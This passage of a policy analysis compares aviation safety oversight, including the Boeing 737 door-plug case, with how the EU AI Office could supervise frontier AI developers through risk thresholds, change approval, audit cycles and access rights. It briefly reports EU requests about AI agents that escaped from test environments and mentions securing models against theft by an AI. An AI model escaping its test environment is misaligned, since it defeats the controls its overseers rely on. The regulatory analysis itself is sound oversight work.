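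In one version of METR's template, a model reaches a cyber risk tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company must then protect the model better against theft and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. If the company loosened the threshold in its Framework to 16 hours, a model that manages 10-hour challenges would fall below the tier, and the company's own rules would no longer require those safeguards.

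A company that changes a risk threshold in its Framework must explain the change in the changelog and send the Office the new text. The Code also requires the Framework to remain state-of-the-art and the company to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. But Measure 1.3 does not require the company to wait before relying on the new threshold, and the examples in Measure 7.6 do not expressly include a change in the company's own criteria. METR's template is stricter because it calls for a new full assessment when the company's basis for accepting a risk changes materially.

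A developer's risk tiers can be compared to an airline's method of scoring risks or to its operations specifications. An airline can probably revise its scoring method by notifying the regulator, which suggests that the Code is no more lenient than aviation oversight. However, an airline can't relax its operations specifications by itself. The risk tiers seem closer to these specifications, because they determine which models the developer may release and with what safeguards, and few other rules would stop a release.

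### Published revisions by OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the public policy that sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first make sure that any such adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the policy tracks.

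Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on persuasion, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Two months earlier, the Code had made harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess, although the timing alone does not show that the Code caused the change. OpenAI must also assess this risk under the Code, regardless of what its public policy covers.

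Neither company needed the AI Office's consent. OpenAI revised its policy before the duties applied, and Google revised its own before the Office could enforce them. The Office must keep companies' submissions confidential, and the Code does not require it to publish its reaction to a revision, so outsiders may never learn whether it objected. The published policies may also differ from the Frameworks the companies send to the Office, since the Code requires them to publish at most a summary.

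### Whether prior approval could keep pace

Prior approval of every change would be unworkable. If the Office supervised 15 providers and each made one small change a week, it would receive 780 applications a year, most of them unimportant to safety. The delay could also do harm, for example if a company had to wait for permission to block a newly discovered way around its safeguards. EASA's guidance addresses a similar problem by letting airlines notify the authority of unforeseen changes "at the earliest opportunity".

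The workload looks more manageable if only major changes need approval. If each of the 15 providers made a major change every two months, the Office would have 90 to review a year. At 30 days per review, it would be working on seven or eight at any time. Part of each review could overlap with the provider's own testing, since the Code suggests that most model evaluations need at least 20 business days. The Office could study the test plan while the tests were running, although it could not finish its review until it had the results.

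A rule like EASA's for sorting changes would help, but the Office could not simply copy its categories. An airline knows in advance whether it is replacing its accountable manager or adding an aircraft type. An AI developer often cannot tell whether more training has made a model materially more dangerous until it has tested the model, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The Office would need categories that depend as far as possible on facts known in advance, such as the amount of extra training or the kind of tool added.

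Belgium's transport ministry, FPS Mobility and Transport, sorts airport changes into three categories, which might suit AI better than two. Its *GDF14 Guidance 2* requires prior approval for some changes and advance notice with a three-week review for others, while airports report the rest afterwards. The AI Office could reserve prior approval for changes that loosen a risk threshold or remove a major safeguard. These are probably rare, and a company can recognise them before it makes them. Developers could give advance notice of substantial post-training and powerful new tools, and report small changes and urgent safety fixes afterwards.

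Each company could also propose its own procedure for minor changes, as airlines do, and the Office would approve the procedure once instead of reviewing every change made under it. The Office would still need to check a sample of the changes classed as minor, because a company could divide a large change into several small ones. Prior approval, like a binding acceptance step, would probably need a change in the law. The advance-notice category might fit into a revision of the Code, whose drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years.

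## Routine surveillance after acceptance

An airline that makes no major changes may need nothing from its authority for years, but its SMS can still deteriorate, for example if a good safety manager leaves or employees stop reporting hazards because nobody responds. Authorities try to detect this through surveillance. The FAA's *Flight Standards Service Oversight* (2012), an order to the agency's staff, defines surveillance as the inspections, audits and similar processes that ensure certificate holders still meet the requirements and perform at the prescribed level. The order makes each airline, not the FAA, responsible for the safety of its operations. Inspectors therefore check whether the airline can find and control its own hazards, rather than trying to find every hazard themselves.

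### The European oversight cycle

ARO.GEN.305, part of the EU's air operations regulation, requires each national authority to plan its oversight of an airline in cycles of no more than 24 months. In each cycle, the authority must carry out audits and inspections, including unannounced ones where appropriate. It must also meet the accountable manager so that both sides know about any significant problems. The amount of inspection depends on the complexity of the airline's work, its past results and the risks involved.

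The authority may shorten the cycle if it has evidence that the airline's safety performance has declined. It may extend the cycle to 36 months if, over the previous 24 months, the airline has:

- shown that it identifies hazards and manages the risks effectively;
- shown that it has full control over its changes;
- received no finding in the most serious category;
- completed all its corrective actions within the time the authority allowed.

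A further extension, to 48 months, is possible if the airline also has an effective system for continuously reporting its safety performance and compliance to the authority, and the authority has approved that system.

Suppose an airline finishes a 24-month cycle in December 2026 and meets all four conditions. The authority may let the next cycle run until December 2029 instead of December 2028. If inspectors find in 2028 that the airline has been missing its deadlines for corrections, the authority has good reason to return to the shorter cycle.

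An airline whose safety management system (SMS) works can be audited less often, which means less disruption. The authority has to judge whether the SMS works, because a well-written manual is not enough to qualify for fewer audits.

The upper limit on the cycle means that inspectors must also visit airlines with no recent accidents or complaints. A regulator with too much to do will tend to visit the companies that have had them, and could overlook an airline that appears to have no problems because its employees are afraid to report any.

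### How the FAA separates design from performance

The FAA plans and records surveillance in its own Safety Assurance System, which is different from safety assurance, one of the four components of an airline's SMS. Inspectors first record what the airline does, including the aircraft it flies and the work it contracts out, which determines the questions they need to ask. They then rate the risks, decide what to examine first and collect the answers. Finally, the inspectors responsible for the airline analyse the results and decide whether to act.

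Inspectors use separate sets of questions for design and performance. The design questions cover whether a procedure would control the hazard if everyone followed it, including who is responsible for the procedure, who has the authority to change it, what controls it contains and how the airline measures its results. The performance questions cover whether employees follow the procedure and whether it produces the intended result.

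For example, an inspector can assess both the design and the performance of the procedure for removing ice from an aircraft's wings before take-off. To assess the design, the inspector might ask whether the procedure makes a particular person responsible for checking the wings, lets that person hold the flight, and requires a second check if snow is still falling. To assess performance, the inspector watches a crew carry out the procedure. As with the mountain approaches, the remedy is more training or more people if the crew skips a check, and a new procedure if ice remains after a correct check.

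If inspectors keep their answers about the manual separate from their answers about practice, a good manual can't make up for bad practice in their assessment. Inspectors also need to check practice more often, because a written procedure stays the same until someone revises it, while practice can slip from one month to the next without any change to the manual.

### Present, suitable, operating and effective

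The Safety Management International Collaboration Group, whose members include the FAA and EASA, developed a finer scale for assessing an SMS, and EASA uses a version of it in its own assessment tool. Inspectors put each element of the SMS on the scale separately:

- **Present:** the company has documented the element.
- **Suitable:** the element fits the company's size and complexity and the risks of its work.
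- **Operating:** people use the element, and it produces results.
- **Effective:** the element achieves its purpose.

The first two steps roughly match the FAA's design questions, and the last two roughly match its performance questions. A new airline can show little beyond the first two steps, so an authority has to return later to assess the others.

An airline's hazard reporting, for example, counts as present if the safety manual explains how to file a report, who reads it and how the airline protects the person who filed it. An inspector can check all of this by reading the manual, without visiting the airline.

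To judge whether the element is suitable, the inspector has to consider who is supposed to use it. An English form on the company's internal website may be fine for pilots but useless to the contractors who load the baggage. They might not have a company login, yet they are well placed to notice when a vehicle has dented an aircraft.

The inspector needs records for the third step. The inspector can pick 20 reports from the past year and trace each from filing to reply. If eight are still open after six months and nobody is responsible for them, the element is barely operating. The inspector can also ask a few pilots when they last filed a report and what came of it.

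Effectiveness is much harder to judge. The number of reports is a poor guide, because a rise from 200 to 300 a year could mean that the operation has become more dangerous or that employees trust the system more. A second source of data helps. Suppose flight recorders show 40 unusually hard landings in a year. If pilots reported 36 of them, the airline is hearing about most of what goes wrong. If they reported six, pilots are withholding information from the company, even if it handles every report promptly and politely. The inspector would then want to know what the airline did with the information and whether hard landings became rarer afterwards.

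Inspectors can rarely tell from accident figures whether a single airline is well run, because a badly run airline can go ten years without a crash. They therefore have to rely on intermediate results.

### The AI Office's dialogues with providers

The AI Office began its surveillance in August 2025 by receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. These dialogues are its first choice for assessing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after 2 August 2026, and to use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient.

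Dialogue is useful in a new field because engineers can explain why a test result is misleading and officials can ask follow-up questions the same day. But it depends on companies being willing to talk, and in the first year they could decline without risking a fine. In March 2026 an official at the Office said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). That information included the mandatory summary of training data. Larger providers are also the most likely to have models with systemic risk, so the voluntary approach was probably weakest where the Office needed it most.

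### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler considered the document's title, "Simple request for information", an understatement. In Mätzler's view, the requests show that the Office expects providers to have used the first year to work out whether their models fall under the rules, prepare their documentation, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

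The requests followed two tracks. The fullest public account of the safety and security track is an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen described four subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, above all so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
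- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

On the copyright and transparency track, the Commission asked companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission was following up on known gaps, much as an aviation authority would return to an airline that had not made a correction.

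Accounts differ slightly on what the figure of "more than 30" companies counts. Euractiv used it for the copyright requests alone. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman used it for companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had received questions about safety, security and training. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) used it as an overall total. Most likely, most recipients got the copyright questions and a smaller group got the safety questions as well. Mätzler supports this reading with a report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. If so, "more than 30" greatly overstates how many companies had to explain their safety practices.

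The Commission did not name the recipients. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires every request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, but the Commission has apparently not published the August deadlines. Little is known about the replies either. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concerned later requests about AI agents that had escaped from test environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

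Some providers did not receive the safety questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Leaving them out is reasonable if officials had already got the answers informally, but outsiders can't tell whether a company wasn't sent the questions because its practices were good or because it was easy to talk to. A European airline can also earn lighter oversight, but ARO.GEN.305 specifies what it must do to qualify.

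The Office chose the subjects of its safety requests well. All four concern what companies do, and three (security, outside evaluators and monitoring after release) correspond to specific commitments in the Code. What the Office can learn depends on the kind of evidence it asked for, which is not clear from Virkkunen's description. If it asked how a company handles outside recommendations, the company could reply with a two-page description of its process. The Office would then know that the process is present and could begin to judge whether it is suitable. If the Office instead asked for every recommendation from the past year, with the company's response and the date of any change, it could see whether the process is operating.

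Even very good written answers are limited, because the company chooses which employees write them and has time to tidy them up. An inspector watching a crew check for ice can see things that nobody would put in a letter.

### Self-assessment under the Code

Between requests, much of the checking falls to the companies themselves, through the yearly self-assessments that signatories need not send to the AI Office.

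Airlines also audit themselves, and their internal auditors probably see far more of the operation than any inspector does. The authority inspects the auditors' work and can compare their findings with its own. If inspectors find six problems in a hangar where the airline's auditors found none, the authority has reason to question the internal audits as well as the hangar's condition. The AI Office could make a similar comparison only if it obtained the company's self-assessment and independently checked some of the same facts.

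In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company has used and the results of its evaluations.

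The AI Office could check a developer's evaluation results by rerunning the evaluation, if it had suitable access to the model. To verify how much computation went into the model, it would need records from the company's data centres or cloud suppliers, since using the finished model reveals little about this.

The Office also has sources of information that do not depend on the provider's management. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations, and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These channels may be very useful, because an employee who knows that a team skipped a test can tell the Office which record to request. But they rely on people choosing to report, so an absence of complaints does not necessarily mean that a company is safe.

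### A capability threshold on the four-step scale

An inspector could apply the aviation scale to a commitment in a Framework, such as the cyber threshold in METR's template. Once a model solves half of the eight-hour hacking challenges, the company owes it stronger protection against theft and has to check customers' identities. An inspector assessing this commitment would need roughly the following evidence:

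| Step | What the inspector has to establish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The Framework defines the threshold, the test, the safeguards and who decides | The current Framework and its changelog |
| Suitable | The test would reveal the ability before it became dangerous, and the safeguards fit the threat | The reasoning behind the eight-hour figure, the test design, the margin for error, reviews by outside security experts |
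| Operating | Staff ran the test when they should have, and applied the safeguards once the model reached the tier | Dated logs of every test run, the record of the decision, system records showing when the safeguards were switched on, staff interviews |
| Effective | The test does not miss dangerous models, and attackers can't get past the safeguards | Repeat tests by independent evaluators, attempts to break in or to pass the identity check, records of misuse detected and missed |

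The AI Office automatically receives the evidence for the first step, and the Model Report should contain much of what the Office needs for the second.

A Framework's suitability can depend on details that look minor. Suppose a company gives its model 50 of these challenges and the model solves 22, or 44%, which is below the 50% threshold. With only 50 challenges, and assuming they are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 58%, so the model's true success rate could well be above the threshold. A suitable Framework would specify what the company must do in that case, for instance apply the safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds 50%. If the Framework only requires the company to compare the model's score with the threshold, the company can release the model without the safeguards and truthfully report that it followed its own rules.

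The third step depends on records that the company might not volunteer. If staff ran the test four times with different tools and the results ranged from 38% to 55%, the inspector needs to see all four results. The inspector also needs the dates. A company that found on 3 May that a model had reached the tier, released it on 20 May and introduced identity checks on 10 June offered the model for three weeks without safeguards set out in its Framework.

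If none of a company's models has reached the tier, there is no such history to examine. An inspector could instead ask for a drill, giving the staff an invented test result and watching what they do. The inspector could then learn whether they know who has to make the decision, whether that person can stop a release, and whether anyone has built the identity check. Airlines similarly rehearse their response to a crash because they can't wait for a real one to find out whether the plan works.

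The last step requires someone to attack the safeguards. Testers with false identities could try to buy access to the model's hacking abilities, and security specialists could try to steal a harmless file stored under the same protection as the model. Suppose 20 testers apply and three get through. The company's records would show 17 refusals and list the other three testers as ordinary customers. Only someone who knows which applications were false can count the failures, so an inspector cannot judge how well the safeguards work from the company's records alone.

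Tests of this kind could be part of the outside evaluations that the Code already requires for many models. Whether the AI Office could order such tests itself depends on its legal powers of access.

### An oversight cycle for AI developers

No law sets how often the AI Office must do any of this. Article 89 of the AI Act allows it to monitor whether providers comply, including whether they adhere to the Code, but sets no interval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out procedures for evaluating a model and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. These procedures apply only after the Commission has decided to act, and do not require it to visit every provider within a given period.

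The Office could reasonably prefer not to have a fixed inspection schedule. Because there are few providers and the technology changes quickly, it may do more good by concentrating on whichever company is about to release the most dangerous model than by reviewing each company in turn. A fixed schedule also gives companies time to prepare for inspections, and can become a routine that officials complete for its own sake.

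EASA's rules address most of these objections by combining the two approaches. The authority directs its effort according to risk, but every airline must have a planned round of audits within the maximum interval. Unannounced inspections make it harder for airlines to prepare. The case for a maximum interval is perhaps stronger in AI. The Office has less independent information about what happens inside a developer than an aviation authority has about an airline, so it has less reason to trust its own view of where the risks are.

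A 24-month cycle would be too slow, since four rounds of six-monthly updates to Model Reports could pass between audits. An annual cycle would fit the Code better. Each year, the Office could ask each company for its self-assessment, choose three commitments from the company's Framework and follow each through all four steps. With 15 providers, the upper end of the drafters' estimate, that would be 45 commitments a year, or almost one a week. That would be a lot of work if each commitment involved interviews and independent tests, but the Office could start with one per company.

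The Office could adopt such a cycle as its own policy without a change to the AI Act, but it could abandon the policy just as easily when it was busy. It could also borrow the European system of extensions. A developer that had controlled its changes well, corrected problems on time and shown that its safeguards withstood independent testing might earn an 18-month interval. At present, a company gets more predictable enforcement simply for signing the Code, however well its Framework works.

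## Boeing's safety management system and the limits of acceptance

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, and left a hole in the side of the cabin. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an emergency exit. The pilots landed safely, and seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The FAA had accepted Boeing's SMS three years before the accident.

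### What the FAA had accepted

In 2009, the FAA asked manufacturers about a possible SMS rule. Boeing replied that it supported the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small", according to *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, an expert panel's later review of the company. The rule the FAA issued in 2015 covered only airlines.

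In December 2015, Boeing committed to a safety management system (SMS) in a settlement with the FAA that resolved 13 investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses. The agreement included Boeing's SMS plan as an appendix. It also covered the accuracy of the stamps workers use to certify finished steps and whether Boeing's corrective actions stayed effective, both of which came up again as problems in the door plug investigation.

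The FAA opened a voluntary SMS programme for manufacturers in 2017 and accepted an industry standard as the programme's basis. It planned to assess a company's processes and procedures and issue a letter if they met the requirements.

The FAA accepted the SMS of Boeing's commercial aircraft division in December 2020. According to the expert panel, acceptance meant that the division had implemented an SMS that met the intent of Part 5, the industry standard and Annex 19. But the SMS did not become operational until June 2021, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The FAA adviser who had helped Boeing develop the SMS told investigators that the agency accepted it because it established the necessary processes and procedures. On the four-step scale that inspectors use, acceptance on this basis is mainly evidence that an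 SMS is present and suitable.

Boeing gave a more favourable account in its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022), writing that the FAA had completed an evaluation of the SMS in July 2021 and found it to be "operating as intended". If so, the evaluation ended about a month after the system started. The NTSB found that the FAA had conducted no surveillance specific to the SMS before the accident. Both accounts can be true if the FAA checked the system at the start and did not follow up.

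After accepting Boeing's SMS, the FAA had little basis for reviewing it again. An FAA manager told investigators that the agency had no guidance on overseeing a voluntary SMS, and none of the inspectors whom investigators interviewed had received training in SMS oversight. Boeing was still extending the system to the 737 production line and expected to finish in 2025, so the SMS the FAA had accepted did not yet fully cover the work that led to the accident.

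### How the bolts went missing

The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023. Its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had already installed the door plug and its four bolts. The next day, Boeing's staff found problems with five rivets beside the plug. Spirit's workers agreed to replace the rivets, but only Boeing's workers could remove finished parts to give them access. Somebody at Boeing had to take out the bolts to open the plug.

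Boeing's instructions required a removal record for opening the door plug, listing the steps for restoring it and the inspections needed afterwards. Nobody created one, so nothing prompted an inspector to check for the bolts. Boeing's workers opened the plug on 18 September and closed it the next day, according to the NTSB's news release, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). The door-team member who usually did this work was on leave. The four colleagues whom investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened such a plug.

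Boeing and the FAA knew that workers struggled with the instruction on removing parts. It ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, 16 compliance cases involved the instruction. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the FAA identified seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued.

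The NTSB called Boeing's SMS "an immature program" that had not proactively identified the risk. The chronology suggests that the SMS did detect a problem with part removals but was slow to correct it. Boeing began a formal risk assessment of part removals in June 2023, partly because of the recurring problems. It was still working on the assessment when the aircraft left the factory, and it did not issue the revised instruction until June 2024.

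Boeing also seems to have overlooked a second hazard, the loss of experience in its workforce. It had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and then hired quickly, including many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to 25–30% over a decade. Boeing's senior vice president of quality did not know of any risk assessment of this change.

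### The expert panel's findings

In 2020, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Congress had ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. The panel first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, so it did most of its work before the door plug accident, which it did not investigate. Its mandate covered large-aircraft manufacturers that certify some of their own work on the FAA's behalf. It had to assess whether their safety processes fostered a culture consistent with ICAO's principles, and how effectively they instilled a commitment to safety above all other priorities.

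The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with employees of Boeing and the FAA. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing's written procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but the panel thought the company had written them with a focus on compliance, and that they did not make clear to an average employee what to do. Boeing also changed the documents constantly. The only explanation given for one revision of its main SMS manual was "Major Rewrite".

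Many employees could not explain the purpose of the SMS, and some doubted that it would last. Boeing's training measures tracked how many people had completed SMS training but not whether they had understood it. Employees did not trust the company's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. The panel could not verify that concerns raised with managers were recorded and resolved systematically. A manager who decided an employee's pay could also end up investigating a safety report from the same chain of command.

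This evidence is limited because the panel did not publish the share of interviewees who gave each answer, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Much of the panel's work also concerned the staff who certify aircraft for the FAA rather than those who build them. But the NTSB found a similar gap in the factory, where none of the 15 people it interviewed from the 737 production line, including managers and contractors, could explain what an SMS was.

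Fifteen people are a small sample, and a mechanic can report a hazard without knowing the term. Several of the fifteen knew how to use the reporting system and felt comfortable raising concerns. The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture but abandoned it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023. It therefore drew no conclusion about the culture as a whole. The two inquiries are still good evidence that Boeing's employees understood much less of the system than the company had put in writing.

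### What the FAA's audits missed

Although the FAA did not monitor Boeing's SMS, it did inspect the Renton factory. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits there and recorded 68 alleged breaches of the rules. None of these referred specifically to the instruction on removing parts, even though inspectors knew of its history.

The NTSB concluded that the FAA's audit planning and records systems could not identify a recurring problem in one manufacturing process. Inspectors knew that a risk-scoring tool shaped their yearly plan, but not how it chose the areas to examine. The agency also typically destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, so it could fail to recognize that a problem had lasted ten years. The NTSB named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause of the accident.

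After the accident, the FAA audited the 737 production line and found compliance problems in Boeing's manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. The process control problems should not have been a surprise, since 33 of the previous year's 68 alleged breaches had concerned the same area.

The US Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, reached similar conclusions in October 2024. Members of Congress had requested the audit in 2021 and it began in July 2022, so the concerns about FAA oversight were not simply hindsight. According to the NTSB's account, the Inspector General found weaknesses in how the FAA planned its audits and identified repeated problems. It recommended that the FAA periodically evaluate Boeing's SMS, including how it connects to the company's quality system. The FAA's target dates for its responses extended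 to March 2028.

The FAA has since tightened its oversight of manufacturers. Under *Safety Management Oversight of Design and Production Approval Holders* (2025), inspectors audit the SMS together with the quality system and, every 12 months, rate each of the SMS's four components on the four-step scale. Under an order on company-wide systems, *Flight Standards Service and Aircraft Certification Service Acknowledgment and Continuing Oversight* (2026), the FAA approves a manufacturer's implementation plan, verifies the finished SMS and evaluates it about a year later. The agency issues a letter after each step, but none of the letters counts as approval of the SMS.

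This procedure addresses the main weakness of the 2020 acceptance, because the FAA now has to reassess the system after it has been running for a while. It is too early to know whether the yearly ratings will reveal problems that the earlier audits missed.

### Whether safety management systems reduce accidents

One failure is weak evidence of how well SMSs work in general, and there is surprisingly little research on them for a requirement that applies to airlines around the world. The main review is Matthew Thomas's *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Thomas found few good empirical evaluations, and much of the evidence came from workplace safety rather than transport. Companies with well-implemented systems tended to have better safety performance, but the studies did not agree on which components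 were responsible.

Good management may partly explain the association between SMS and fewer accidents, because a well-managed company is likely to have fewer accidents and also to take its SMS seriously. The FAA's retrospective review of accidents for its 2024 rule could not separate the effect of an SMS from that of good management.

Comparing accident rates at airlines with and without an SMS would be difficult because serious accidents are so rare. Suppose airlines without an SMS have one serious accident per million flights, and an SMS halves that rate. A study would need about 45 million flights in each group, with about 68 accidents in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An airline with 200,000 flights a year would take about 225 years to fly that many. Researchers would also struggle to find large international airlines without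 an SMS, because ICAO's standards now require one.

Supporters of SMSs can reply that airline safety improved greatly while the systems spread, but the overall trend can't separate their effect from those of other improvements. US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. That period began six years before the FAA's SMS rule and nine years before the large airlines had to have a complete system. SMSs may still have contributed, because some airlines adopted them voluntarily before they had to, but pilot training, cockpit warning systems and the sharing of safety data were also improving.

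The case for SMSs therefore rests more on their logic than on measured reductions in accidents. Requiring a company to look for hazards and check its safeguards seems sensible, but the evidence does not justify assuming that a company is safer because it has produced the required documents. This applies at least as much to AI developers.

### What the case implies for AI Frameworks

Many separate teams have to apply a Framework, as with Boeing's SMS manual. A developer's safety specialists could write an excellent one while the engineers who adapt models for business customers hardly know it exists. The AI Office could look for this gap by interviewing 15 people who train, test or release models and asking each what they would do if a deadline left no time for a required test. Their answers should match the Framework, even if they don't know the Code's terminology.

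Boeing's experience also suggests that a reasoned finding on each Framework should state which teams and models officials examined, whether they saw the procedures in use, and when they will check again. Otherwise, people could mistake a judgement about documents for a judgement about the whole company, for years afterwards.

The problem at Boeing was largely the FAA's poor surveillance, not its acceptance of the SMS. The NTSB did not blame the acceptance for the accident, and nothing in its account suggests that inspectors relaxed because of it. A regulator that accepts a system and then inspects it properly may do well. But Boeing publicly cited the acceptance as evidence of its progress on safety, and readers could not have known that the FAA was not monitoring the SMS.

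The Office also needs to recognise repeated failures. Suppose a developer reports in March that it ran a cyber test late, in September that it used the wrong version of the model, and the following March that it lost some of the results. Officials who assess each Model Report separately might treat these as three small mistakes. If they recorded problems by process and kept the records long enough, they could see that the company's testing procedure was unreliable. Frequent revisions to the same part of a Framework deserve similar attention, although some might reflect improvements.

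The AI Act's duties are binding, which gives the AI Office an advantage the FAA lacked. Boeing's SMS was voluntary, so inspectors could not treat its weaknesses as breaches of an SMS regulation.

The comparison is weaker for checking the product. After the accident, the FAA grounded the affected 737-9s until their door plugs passed inspection. By the end of January 2024, airlines had inspected all but four of the 171 aircraft, and every plug inspected had its bolts. The inspections could be done quickly because an engineering drawing specifies where each bolt belongs, but no comparable drawing exists for a safe AI model. The AI Office can check that a developer has switched on a particular safeguard, but establishing that the safeguard is sufficient is much harder.

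Aviation authorities can also compare accident rates over millions of flights, while the most serious harms covered by the Code are too rare or too new to provide a useful rate. The FAA had detailed technical standards, long experience with Boeing and regular access to its factory, but it still failed to get the company to correct a known problem.

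## Access to records, premises, staff and models

Without access to Boeing's factory, FAA inspectors would have known little beyond what Boeing chose to send them, though that access did not guarantee good oversight. Aviation inspectors can use their broad rights of access on any working day. The AI Office can get much deeper access to the product itself, but only after completing several steps, and it has no right to enter a developer's offices to check how the company manages a model's risks.

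### What an aviation inspector may see

In the United States, 14 CFR 119.59 lets the FAA inspect or test an airline "at any time or place" to check whether it complies with the law, its certificate and its operations specifications. Inspectors do not need to suspect a breach or give notice. At its main base, the airline must keep a current list of where each required record is and who is responsible for it, and those people must produce the records for inspectors.

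Part 5 also requires an airline to keep the results of its safety assurance work for at least five years, and the record of a risk assessment for as long as the resulting control remains relevant.

Inspectors also have access to the cockpit, which is closed to almost everyone else. Under 14 CFR 121.548, an inspector who shows the captain an official credential during an inspection must be given "free and uninterrupted access" to the pilots' compartment. Section 121.581 requires the airline to provide a seat there, usually called the jump seat.

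An inspector in the jump seat can see things that records rarely show. On the approach to the mountain airport in the earlier example, the inspector could see whether the captain follows the technique taught in the simulator and whether the first officer speaks up when the aircraft is too high. Pilots probably fly more carefully with an inspector behind them, so one good flight proves little, but a crew that never learned the procedure can't hide that by being careful.

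European inspectors have similar rights. Under ORO.GEN.140, an airline must give them access at any time to any facility, aircraft, document, record, data or procedure relevant to its certified activity, including work it has contracted out. They may board commercial aircraft and stay on during the flight, although the commander can keep them out of the cockpit for safety reasons. The air operations regulation also lets them copy records, ask for oral explanations on site and inspect without notice.

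EASA oversees some companies directly, such as aircraft designers. Article 83 of Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, allows it to demand information and oral explanations from these companies, enter their premises and copy their records. EASA must get a court's permission before entering if national law requires it.

### What refusal costs an airline

The FAA can suspend all or part of an American airline's certificate if the airline fails to produce the certificate, its operations specifications or a required record on request. In Europe, if an airline denies inspectors access to its facilities during normal operating hours after two written requests, the authority must record a finding in the most serious category and act immediately to prohibit or limit the airline's activities. Few airlines would gain anything by refusing, because they could lose the right to fly while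 the dispute continued.

Certification also gives regulators access abroad. The FAA has no general right to enter a hangar in another country, but a foreign repair station needs an FAA certificate to work on American airliners, and a certified station must let the FAA inspect it at any time.

### Requests for information and structured dialogue

The AI Office's basic power is to request documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. This seems broad enough to cover the yearly self-assessment, dated test logs and internal messages about whether to delay a release, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. The scientific panel may also prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its own work.

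A provider's lawyers may answer a request for information on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or answering it incorrectly.

Model providers must answer the August 2026 requests, even though these are titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and the article has no voluntary version. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It lets companies decline a simple request, but not a request made by formal decision. This distinction applies only to the AI systems that the Omnibus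 places under the AI Office's supervision.

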